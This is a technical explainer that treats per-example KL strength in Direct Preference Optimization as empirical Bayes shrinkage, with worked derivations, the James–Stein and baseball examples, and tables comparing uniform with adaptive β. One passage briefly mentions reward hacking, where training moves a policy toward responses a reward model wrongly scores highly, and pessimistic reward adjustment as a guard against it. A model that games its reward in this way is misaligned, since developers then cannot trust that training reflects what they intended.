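# Per-example KL strength in preference optimization as adaptive shrinkage

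## Background: learning from preferences, and shrinking noisy estimates

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons in which a person, or another AI model, has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train the model to write responses more like the preferred ones, with a penalty that keeps it close to its version at the start of this stage. A coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty, and most training runs use the same β for every comparison in the dataset.

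Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, which is how far to trust each of many noisy measurements and how far to pull it towards a common centre. They call this pulling shrinkage, and they use empirical Bayes methods to estimate the right amount from the data. Some recent training methods let the KL strength β differ between comparisons, and shrinkage theory offers a way to judge when that should help.

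### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Post-training is the training developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds of optimization. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model the format of questions and answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules, and its data are noisier than instruction fine-tuning data.

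Preference optimization trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, the preferred one y_w (w for "win") and the other y_l (l for "lose"). A person can label the pair, but in most of the popular datasets, according to Lambert, a strong AI model rates the outputs of other models. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used a cruder method, taking the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

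To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a response winning depends only on the reward margin g = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l):

P(y_w beats y_l) = logistic(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

At a margin of 0, both responses are equally likely to win. At a margin of 1 the better response wins about 73% of the time, and at a margin of 3 about 95%. The model therefore includes label noise. Even if every labeller is careful, about 27% of pairs with a true margin of 1 will have the worse response labelled as the winner. For these mislabelled pairs, g is negative, because it is the labelled winner's reward minus the labelled loser's. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged, a fact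 used below.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The language model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the checkpoint that the policy started from. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y that π generates, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

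The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19.

Preference training then aims to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

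*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The KL strength, β, sets how heavily distance from the reference policy counts against reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization. What remains is the KL divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that does not depend on π. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

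π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. In other words, the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and β governs how steeply.

For a single preference pair the result becomes simpler still. Define the log-ratio margin d as the change in the log-odds between the two responses, relative to the reference model:

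d = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves d = g/β. For a pair with a reward margin of 1, the best policy has d = 2 when β = 0.5, so it multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better response by about 7. When β = 0.1, it has d = 10 and multiplies those odds by about 22,000. Even this large factor can come from a small change per token, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). Over 200 tokens, d = 10 averages 0.05 per token.

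### Direct Preference Optimization

The older way to pursue this objective takes two steps: fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then improve the policy against it by reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Since d = g/β at the optimum, one can read the relation backwards, as g = β·d, and treat β·d as the policy's own estimate of the reward margin. Putting that estimate into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted probability for each label, and training makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The DPO loss is

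L = − average over pairs i of log logistic(β · d_i)

Each pair pushes the policy to raise y_w relative to y_l, with a strength proportional to β · logistic(−β·d_i). The push is strong while the policy ranks the pair against its label and fades as the policy comes to rank y_w well above y_l. This is sensible when the label is correct, but a mislabeled pair pushes hardest when the policy ranks it correctly.

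The relation d = g/β describes the optimum of the penalized objective, or the minimum of the loss when there are enough labels to show how often each response would win. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair alone has no finite minimum, because log logistic(β·d) keeps rising as d grows. In an actual run, d stays finite largely because all pairs share the same network weights and training stops after a limited number of steps.

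The DPO loss gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert points out, whether ten annotators would all agree on it or split six to four. It also holds β fixed throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and Lambert notes that the best value depends on both the model and the data. DPO and its variants tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers of leading models still use them widely because they are so simple.

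### Estimating many quantities at once

The statistical half of the subject starts from a plain set-up. There are k unknown numbers θ_1, …, θ_k, and one noisy measurement of each:

y_i = θ_i + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ_i²

Here y_i is a measured number, not a response. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) gives the standard name for this, the normal means problem. The θ_i might be the effects of schools on test scores or the true abilities of baseball players. The obvious estimate of θ_i is y_i itself, which is unbiased and hard to criticize for any single θ_i taken alone.

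As a group, though, the measurements are more spread out than the true values. If the true values vary around a centre μ with variance τ², and every measurement has the same noise variance σ², then the measurements have variance τ² + σ². The highest measurements are usually high partly because of noise, and the true values behind them tend to be closer to μ.

This suggests keeping only a fraction b of each measurement's distance from the centre, so that the estimate becomes μ + b(y_i − μ). Its average squared error is

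b²σ² + (1 − b)²τ²

where b²σ² is the noise that survives and (1 − b)²τ² is the error that comes from pulling true differences inwards. With b = 1, no shrinkage at all, the error is σ². Lowering b to 0.9 removes 19% of the noise term and adds only 1% of τ². A little shrinkage is therefore almost free, and some amount of it always pays when there is any noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction, b = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and at that value the error is b·σ². When noise and true variation are equally large, b is one half and so is the remaining error.

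Bayesian reasoning leads to the same place. Let the prior for each θ_i, meaning the distribution assumed before seeing y_i, be normal with mean μ and variance τ². After the measurement, the expected value of θ_i is

posterior mean = μ + b_i(y_i − μ), with b_i = τ²/(τ² + σ_i²)

Here b_i is the shrinkage factor, where 1 leaves the measurement unchanged and 0 replaces it with the prior centre. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods in economics, shows that the formula gives the best linear prediction of θ_i even when the distributions are not normal, as the derivation assumes, provided that the means and variances are right. That condition includes prior independence, which Hull and Kolesár call precision independence, meaning that an item's noise level carries no information about its true value. In their example, it fails in a district where better schools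 attract more pupils and so have more precise estimates.

### Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein result

Computing the posterior mean requires μ and τ², which are usually unknown. In classical Bayesian work, the analyst fixes the prior before looking at the data. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the prior from all the measurements together, then applies it to each one. The simplest method in Hull and Kolesár's review estimates μ as the average of the y_i, and τ² as the variance of the y_i minus the average noise variance. The subtraction is needed because the variance of the y_i includes noise as well as true variation.

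Hull and Kolesár apply shrinkage to estimates for elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, with 172 combinations of school and grade. The estimated school effects have a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the spread of pupils' test scores, and an average standard error of 0.052. After subtracting the variance due to noise, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.109. The shrinkage factors average 0.81, and they calculate that shrinking cuts the mean squared error by 24%.

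Shrinkage can reduce error even when the true values don't come from a common distribution. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when there are three or more means to estimate, some other estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit estimator that does this. When the noise variance is 1, it multiplies each y_i by 1 − (k − 2)/Σy_j². If all the true values are zero, its expected total squared error is 2, compared with k for the raw measurements. The advantage decreases as the true values move away from zero.

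Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed where this multiplier comes from. If the θ_i have a normal prior centred on zero and the noise variance is 1, then (k − 2)/Σy_j² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), which equals 1 − b. The James–Stein rule is therefore the posterior mean with an estimate in place of the prior variance.

They also tested it on baseball, using the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages over the rest of the season. They shrank each average towards the group mean, keeping only about a fifth of its distance from the mean, a fraction they estimated from the data. On a scale that gives every player a noise variance of about 1, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinking improved the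 prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris had included him because he was known to be an exceptional hitter. He began the season at .400, his shrunken estimate was .290, and he hit .346 from then on. Shrinkage lowers the total error but can increase the error for individual items whose true values are outliers. Hull and Kolesár show that an item's shrunken estimate is worse in expectation than its raw measurement when its true value lies more than √(2 + σ_i²/τ²) prior standard deviations from the centre. With noise and true variation equal, that is about 1.7 standard deviations.

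The James–Stein rule applies the same factor to every measurement, which is reasonable when all of them are equally noisy, as the 18 batting averages roughly were. DPO similarly applies one β to every preference pair, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, much as a small shrinkage factor keeps an estimate close to its centre. But preference pairs can differ a great deal in how informative their labels are. For example, a label that ranks a large model's answer above a tiny model's is different evidence from one that ranks two drafts of nearly equal quality. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed β for all pairs may be inadequate for real datasets, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism.

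## How a per-example KL strength acts as a shrinkage factor

If one β does not suit every preference pair, a trainer needs a rule for setting β for each pair. Standard results from shrinkage theory give such a rule for a simplified problem, in which the trainer already has a noisy estimate of each pair's reward margin. DPO solves a somewhat different problem, where the same change to β can have a weaker effect than expected under the rule, or even the opposite effect.

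### From a noisy margin to a larger β

For a single prompt, the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence has d = g/β0, where β0 is the KL strength the trainer would choose if they knew the rewards exactly. In practice, they have only an estimate ĝ_i, which is the true margin g_i plus noise with variance σ_i². This estimate might come from a reward model or from the votes of several annotators. We assume for now that the true margins are normally distributed with mean zero and variance τ², that the noise is also normal, and that prior independence holds.

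Since the trainer doesn't know g_i, a reasonable aim is to maximize the objective on average over the values that g_i might still have, given ĝ_i. The objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β0 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward appears only in the first term, multiplied by a probability, so averaging over possible rewards replaces r with its posterior mean. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour already relies on this fact. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 proof of it by Ramachandran and Amir, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it as a step in a longer argument. Those results concern expected reward without a KL penalty, but the penalty does not contain the reward, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

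As a small check, take a prompt with two responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5, and β0 = 1. Suppose the margin is either 3 or −1, with equal chances. Its mean is 1, so the best policy gives the first response a probability of logistic(1), or 73%. Averaging the best policies for the two separate cases, 95% and 27%, gives 61%, which scores 0.59 on the average objective, compared with 0.62 for the 73% policy.

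The posterior mean of the margin is b_i·ĝ_i, with b_i = τ²/(τ² + σ_i²). Putting it in place of g gives

d_i = b_i · ĝ_i / β0 = ĝ_i / β_i, where β_i = β0 / b_i = β0 · (1 + σ_i²/τ²)

The trainer can therefore either shrink the estimate and keep β0, or keep the raw estimate and raise β, and both give the same policy for that prompt. With β0 = 0.1 and τ² = 1, a fairly precise estimate with σ_i² = 0.25 has b_i = 0.8 and β_i = 0.125, while an imprecise one with σ_i² = 4 has b_i = 0.2 and β_i = 0.5. If both pairs have an estimated margin of 2, the policy moves to d = 16 on the first and d = 4 on the second. An exact measurement of the same margin would justify d = 20.

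An ordinary hyperparameter search usually does not give β0. If every pair had noise as large as the true variation, the ideal single β would be 2·β0, and a search on that data should find a value close to that. Multiplying that value by 1 + σ_i²/τ² would then shrink every margin twice.

The same algebra shows why squared error, the usual yardstick in shrinkage theory, is a fair one here. A policy π falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β0 · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. For a prompt with two responses, of which π* gives the first a probability p, this is roughly

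p(1 − p) · (error in the margin)² / (2·β0)

as long as the error is small compared with β0. For larger errors the cost grows more slowly than the square. The posterior mean is still the best input in that case, because the argument from linearity does not use the approximation.

### Conditions for the equivalence

The prior for the margins must be centred at zero. This is natural when both responses come from the same model and haven't been labelled yet, since their order is arbitrary and swapping them flips the sign of the margin. The label then counts as part of the evidence behind ĝ_i. A zero-centred prior is much less natural for data like that of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which pairs a large model's response with a tiny model's, because one would expect a positive margin before reading either response.

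With a prior mean of μ, the posterior mean becomes b_i·ĝ_i + (1 − b_i)·μ. The second term doesn't depend on ĝ_i, so rescaling ĝ_i cannot reproduce it. Suppose μ = 1, τ² = 1, σ_i² = 4 and ĝ_i = −1. The posterior mean is then 0.6, so the policy should move towards the first response, but dividing −1 by any positive β_i moves it towards the second.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) supplies the missing additive offset by changing the DPO loss to −log logistic(β·d_i − Δ_i). A positive Δ_i raises the target for d_i by Δ_i/β. Matching this target to the posterior mean gives Δ_i = μ·σ_i²/τ², alongside β_i = β0/b_i. In the example, Δ_i = 4 and β_i = 0.5, so d_i = (−1 + 4)/0.5 = 6, which equals the required 0.6/0.1.

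Amini and colleagues use their offset for a different purpose. They make Δ_i increase with the difference between the two responses' scores, which measures how much better the preferred response is. In one experiment they steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews and plotted reward against KL divergence for many runs. Depending on the size of the dataset, 66% to 100% of the runs with the best trade-offs used the offset. This is decent evidence that an offset can help, but it does not test an offset that grows with noise. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also varies the offset by pair, making it smaller where the margin is narrow and the label therefore doubtful.

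A second condition is that all responses to a prompt share one shrinkage factor. β multiplies the divergence of the whole distribution over responses, so it cannot be 0.1 for one response and 0.5 for another. For example, a prompt might have three responses, with estimated margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If a per-pair scheme multiplies these margins by 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the results are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. No policy can have these margins, because the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the other two, 1.6.

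*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a set of pairwise log-odds can come from one score per response only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. When they don't, a larger network cannot remove the resulting error. The paper considers human preferences that already violate this condition. A per-pair β can violate it even when the original estimates satisfied it, and training then settles on a compromise between the inconsistent log-odds. Shrinking the rewards of all the responses jointly avoids this, since differences between posterior mean rewards always satisfy the condition, but the result may no longer be equivalent to using one β per pair.

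The derivation also treats each prompt as a separate problem, as if the policy could move on one without moving on the others. To see what depends on this, multiply the objective for the raw estimate by b_i:

b_i · [expected estimated reward − β_i · KL] = b_i · expected estimated reward − β0 · KL

The right-hand side is the objective for the shrunken estimate. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which policy is best for a single prompt, so using β_i and shrinking the reward give the same result there. But a network shares parameters across prompts, and training maximizes the sum of their objectives. Using β_i without the multiplier gives a pair with b_i = 0.2 five times the weight in that sum that it would have if the trainer shrank its reward instead. The noisiest pairs would then have the most influence wherever improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. Multiplying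 each example's objective by b_i removes the difference.

### A prior over rewards and a prior over responses

This account is easy to confuse with an older, better-known Bayesian account of the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior over responses and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives the posterior, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, which is also the optimum of the penalized objective. They show that maximizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and the posterior, which is variational inference.

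They mainly ask why the penalty exists, and point out that without it the policy would collapse onto the highest-reward text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the result with a shorter proof and calls the optimum a Gibbs posterior, the general name for a Bayes-like update that uses an exponentiated score in place of the likelihood.

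In this account, the uncertainty is about which response to write, and the reward is treated as known, so neither σ_i² nor τ² appears. Korbak and colleagues concede that the account so far offers little help with choosing hyperparameters, which include β. The shrinkage argument also needs a prior over rewards. The two accounts can be combined, with β0 setting how far a known reward should move the policy from the reference model and b_i discounting the reward for noise.

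Running them together changes the answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put an uncertain reward into the account of Korbak and colleagues and average the evidence exp(r/β) over it. If the reward is normal with mean m and variance v, the result is the same as for a known reward of

m + v/(2β)

Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential gives more weight to possible high rewards than to possible low ones. Hahami and colleagues also derive a pessimistic version, in which an adversary can worsen the reward distribution subject to a penalty, and the effective reward is m − v/(2β). The posterior mean m is halfway between the two effective rewards.

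These differences are substantial at common values of β. Suppose two responses have posterior mean rewards of 1 and 0, with variances of 0.2 and 0, and β = 0.1. The bonus or penalty for the first response is 0.2/(2 × 0.1) = 1. The optimistic version gives d = 20, the posterior mean gives d = 10, and the pessimistic version leaves d at 0. If both responses had the same variance, the extra terms would cancel and all three versions would give d = 10.

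Hahami and colleagues prefer the pessimistic version as a guard against reward hacking, where training moves a policy toward responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly. Shrinkage protects less against this because it is optimal on average over errors that behave like random noise, and the errors that training exploits are not a random sample. A reward model can also be confidently wrong about text unlike its training data, in which case σ_i² is small and b_i is close to 1.

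### One label per pair

The analysis so far started from a number, ĝ_i, whereas DPO starts from labels and fits the log-odds of preference. Its loss is smallest when β·d equals the actual log-odds, a standard result that Wills and colleagues restate for preference data. If a pair has many labels, the shrinkage rule still applies. When 8 of 10 annotators prefer the same response, the fitted log-odds are log(8/2), or 1.39, which can serve as ĝ_i. With a noise variance of 0.6 and τ² = 1, the rule gives β_i = 0.16, and the optimal d falls from 13.9 to 8.7.

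Most preference pairs have only one label, so the loss on the pair alone has no finite minimum. This holds for every β, so raising β_i doesn't lower the optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to DPO as a whole: if one response always wins in the data, the optimal policy gives the other zero probability whatever the KL strength. A few more labels don't reliably help. With a true preference rate of 80%, three independent labels all favour the better response about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

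They demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and no prompt. The dataset compared each pair once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every KL strength they tried. They also found that a response with no wins in the data ended up with zero probability, regardless of the KL strength. They consider this more likely in real data, where most possible responses appear rarely or only once.

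According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem because the reward model underfits in practice. It assigns finite rewards where an exact fit to the data would require infinite ones, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their own remedy is Identity Preference Optimization, or IPO. It maximizes the probability of winning instead of the log-odds. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, so DPO rewards both equally, while IPO values the second far less. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the optimum stays finite. The loss for a single pair is

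(d_i − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target for d is 5, and with β = 0.5 it is 1. Setting β_i = β0/b_i makes the target b_i/(2·β0), which is proportional to b_i even with a single label, as the shrinkage rule requires.

In IPO, however, a per-example β shrinks a constant rather than an estimate for each pair. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that IPO pulls every pair towards the same reward margin of one half, whether the preferred response is slightly or vastly better. A per-example β can therefore hold the policy back on noisy pairs, but on clean pairs there is no margin information for it to preserve, apart from what the network picks up by averaging over similar pairs.

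### β as a step size

*Direct Preference Optimization* gives a gradient with β as a factor, so β has a second effect in DPO that works against the first. At the start of training, when d = 0, the push on a pair, β · logistic(−β·d), equals β/2. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes the first step five times as large. It also reduces how far the policy has to move, since fitting a preference of 73% requires d to reach about 9.9 with β = 0.1 but only 2.0 with β = 0.5. A high β_i on a noisy pair thus lowers the value of d that fits the pair, but makes the policy move towards it faster at first.

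With a single label there is no finite target, so what matters is how far the pair has moved when training stops. This is easy to work out for an idealized pair. Suppose small gradient steps act on d directly, starting from zero, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Then d satisfies

β·d + exp(β·d) = 1 + β²·t

The table gives d at four stopping times. In the last column, the loss of the β = 0.5 pair is multiplied by b = 0.2, the correction already needed because of shared weights.

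| Training time t | d with β = 0.1 | d with β = 0.5 | d with β = 0.5 and loss × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 | 12.4 |

Until d reaches about 7.6, the pair with the larger β is further from the reference model, so a short run reverses the intended shrinkage. In a long run the larger β holds the pair back, but the ratio of the two pairs' d values is still 0.34 at t = 10,000, above the rule's 0.2. Multiplying the loss by b_i fixes the early reversal because every pair then starts with a push of β0/2. However, when the policy ranks a pair against its label, so that d is negative, a noisy pair still gets a somewhat larger push than a clean one (0.092 versus 0.062 at d = −5).

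*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes the same point about a single β for the whole dataset. Under plain gradient descent, lowering β also lowers the effective learning rate, so it is hard to tell what a sweep over β has measured. In some of the paper's runs, the loss curves nearly coincide but the KL divergences from the reference model differ several-fold, because the loss depends on β and d only through their product. A trainer who varies β by example therefore can't judge the result by the training loss.

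Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. This cancels much of the step-size effect when all pairs share one β. Adam cannot cancel the effect for pairs with different β_i in the same batch, because it rescales only their combined gradient. The step-size effect is therefore a bigger problem for per-example schemes than for ordinary tuning.

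The two effects may explain why papers describe β in contradictory ways. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which assigns each pair its own β, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference model. This is the opposite of the KL reading, but it fairly describes how the first column of numbers compares with the second early in training. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports both effects in a comparison of two mathematical reasoning runs using SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The run with β = 10 had a larger initial gradient update than the run with β = 2, despite a lower learning rate, but it collapsed later and reached a slightly lower peak score. This is only an illustration, since there were just two runs and their learning rates differed, but it matches the pattern in the table.

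### Early stopping and shared weights

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues name early stopping as one standard remedy for the missing optimum. In the table, stopping at t = 100 instead of 10,000 cuts d by a factor of ten for the pair with β = 0.1, which is more than any plausible b_i would.

Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that early stopping can achieve much of the KL penalty's effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty increased the learned reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. Stopping at a chosen divergence did about as well. The paper describes this as an implicit KL penalty, but expresses doubt that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues extends to it. Stopping applies to all pairs at once, so it can act like a larger β for the whole dataset but cannot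 adapt the shrinkage to each pair's σ_i².

Shared weights matter more for individual pairs. A network usually cannot change d on one pair without changing it on similar pairs, whose labels often conflict. If the network treats 100 pairs alike and 80 of their labels agree, the result is the same as for one pair with 100 labels. The log-odds are log 4, and d = 13.9 at β = 0.1. The optimum is now finite, and the estimate has much less sampling noise because it uses 100 labels instead of one. The relevant σ_i² is the noise that remains after pooling, which can be far smaller than the noise in a single label.

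Pooling also makes a badly weighted per-example β more harmful. For example, a large group of pairs might share one d, with half of them clean (90% of labels in agreement) and half noisy (60%). A uniform β of 0.1 fits the average rate of 75% and gives d = 11.0, while the clean half alone would give 22.0. Raising β to 0.5 for the noisy half lowers the shared d to 1.4, because the noisy pairs' own optimal d is much smaller and they now have five times the weight. Multiplying their loss by 0.2 brings d back up to 4.3, which is still well below the uniform result, so the scheme holds back the clean pairs as well as the noisy ones.

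One reason is that labels with 60% agreement are noisy in a different way from those in the derivation, where noise scattered ĝ_i evenly around the true margin. Careless labelling instead pulls the preference rate towards 50%, and collecting more labels does not correct this bias. Suppose annotators respond to only half the true margin, so that they pick the better response with probability logistic(g/2). At a margin of 1.39, they would pick it 67% of the time instead of 80%. Even with unlimited labels, DPO at β = 0.1 would settle at d = 6.9, half the value implied by the true margin.

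The correct adjustment here is to lower β to 0.05. This fits Lee and colleagues' description of β as the inverse temperature of a classifier, since a lower β means that DPO's model predicts less agreement for a given d. Lowering β in this way doubles the estimate but also its standard error, so with few labels the trainer would also need shrinkage, which raises β again. A scheme therefore has to distinguish between few labels and unreliable labels, because detecting only that a pair is "noisy" doesn't determine whether to raise or lower its β.

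## When adaptive shrinkage beats uniform shrinkage

A per-example β is worth the trouble only if it beats the best single β. Shrinkage theory shows how large the gain can be and how accurate the shrinkage factors must be to achieve it. The calculations here use the same simplified problem and assumptions as before, and treat each noise variance σ_i² as known.

### The cost of a single factor

Suppose the trainer multiplies every margin estimate ĝ_i by the same factor c. Completing the square in the earlier error formula, c²σ_i² + (1 − c)²τ², gives

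error_i = b_i·σ_i² + (c − b_i)²·(τ² + σ_i²)

The first term is the error with the example's own best factor, b_i, and the rest is the error added by using a different factor. The same deviation from b_i adds more error on a noisy example, because its ĝ_i tends to be larger and the wrong factor therefore changes the estimate more.

Averaging over examples and minimizing gives a best uniform factor of τ² / (τ² + average noise variance). If τ² = 1, and half the examples have σ² = 0.25 and half have σ² = 4, the average noise variance is 2.125 and the best uniform factor is 1/3.125 = 0.32.

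| Rule | Error on clean half | Error on noisy half | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.125 |
| Best uniform factor (0.32) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive factors (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Adaptive factors cut the error by 26% compared with the best uniform rule. Most of the improvement comes from the clean examples, where the error falls by 0.29, compared with 0.07 on the noisy ones. The uniform factor has to be low enough to reduce the error on the noisy half, and this nearly doubles the error on the clean half compared with not shrinking. In this example, adapting helps mainly because it shrinks the clean examples less.

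With β0 = 0.1, the uniform factor corresponds to β = 0.3125, the average of the two adaptive values, 0.125 and 0.5. The same holds for any mixture of noise levels, because β_i increases linearly with the noise variance.

The gain from adapting also has a simple form. Subtracting one mean error from the other leaves

gain = τ² · (average of the b_i − c)

with c at its best uniform value. That value is the harmonic mean of the b_i, which is always below their ordinary average unless they are all equal. If every example is equally noisy, the gain is therefore zero, and it stays small when the noise levels differ only modestly. The next table keeps τ² = 1 and moves the two halves further apart.

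| Noise variances of the two halves | Best uniform error | Adaptive error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.25 and 4 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.1 and 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 40% |

Adaptive shrinkage beats uniform shrinkage substantially only when the noise levels vary widely and the noise is roughly the same size as the true variation. If both noise variances in the 0.25-and-4 case were a hundred times smaller, their ratio would still be sixteen, but the reduction would be only 1.6% because every b_i would be close to 1. Making them a hundred times larger also gives 1.6%, because every b_i is then close to 0.

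### How accurate the factors must be

A trainer has to estimate the factors. Let b̂_i be the estimate for example i, and suppose that it is independent of the ĝ_i it multiplies, as it would be if it came from separate annotations. (Rules that compute the factor from ĝ_i itself need a different analysis.) The error formula then holds with b̂_i in place of c, and averaging over the possible values of b̂_i gives a condition. Adaptive shrinkage beats the best uniform factor only if

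average of (τ² + σ_i²)·E(b̂_i − b_i)²  <  average of (τ² + σ_i²)·(b_i − c)²

The left side is the weighted squared error of the estimated factors, and the right side is the weighted spread of the true factors around the uniform one. In the two-group example, the right side is 0.18, so adaptive shrinkage beats uniform shrinkage only if the weighted squared error is below 0.18.

Suppose the trainer has a classifier that sorts examples into clean and noisy, and gives them factors of 0.8 and 0.2. Treating a clean example as noisy adds 0.45 to the example's error, while treating a noisy one as clean adds 1.8, four times as much. If the classifier is wrong equally often in both directions, the scheme does as well as a single tuned factor for all examples when the classifier's error rate is 16%. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would therefore do worse than the single factor.

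The trainer can improve on this by allowing for the classifier's mistakes. At an error rate of 16%, the examples marked clean have an average noise variance of 0.85, so their best common factor is 0.54 instead of 0.8. For those marked noisy, it is 0.23. These factors give a mean error of 0.62, which recovers about a third of the possible gain. In effect, the trainer is shrinking the factors themselves towards the uniform value, and should shrink them more when the noise estimates are less reliable.

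Errors in a continuous noise estimate similarly reduce the gain from adapting. If every estimate of σ_i² is off by a factor of two, with overestimates and underestimates equally likely, the gain falls from 0.18 to about 0.14. If the estimates are off by a factor of four, it falls to about 0.01.

Beating the raw estimates is a much easier test. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, give a formula for the expected gain over leaving a measurement alone, once its value is known. If the right fraction to remove is s and the trainer removes ŝ, the gain is

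(2s − ŝ)·ŝ·ĝ_i²

Shrinking therefore helps as long as the trainer removes less than twice the right fraction, s. When the noise variance is larger than τ², s is above one half, so any amount of shrinkage towards the centre helps.

### A tuned β is already empirical Bayes

Developers commonly train with several values of β and keep the one that does best on validation data. In the simplified problem, this amounts to choosing the factor c with the lowest error across the whole dataset. This is uniform empirical Bayes, because developers use all the examples together to learn how much to shrink each one. With enough validation data, they would choose a c close to 0.32 in the two-group example without estimating τ² or any σ_i².

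A per-example scheme should therefore be compared with a tuned β. Adaptive factors cut the error from 2.125 with no shrinkage to 0.50, but a single tuned factor achieves 89% of that reduction. The untuned baseline is so weak that even random factors beat it. If the trainer chose between 0.8 and 0.2 by coin toss for each example, the mean error would be 1.06, which is half the error of the raw estimates but much worse than the tuned factor's 0.68.

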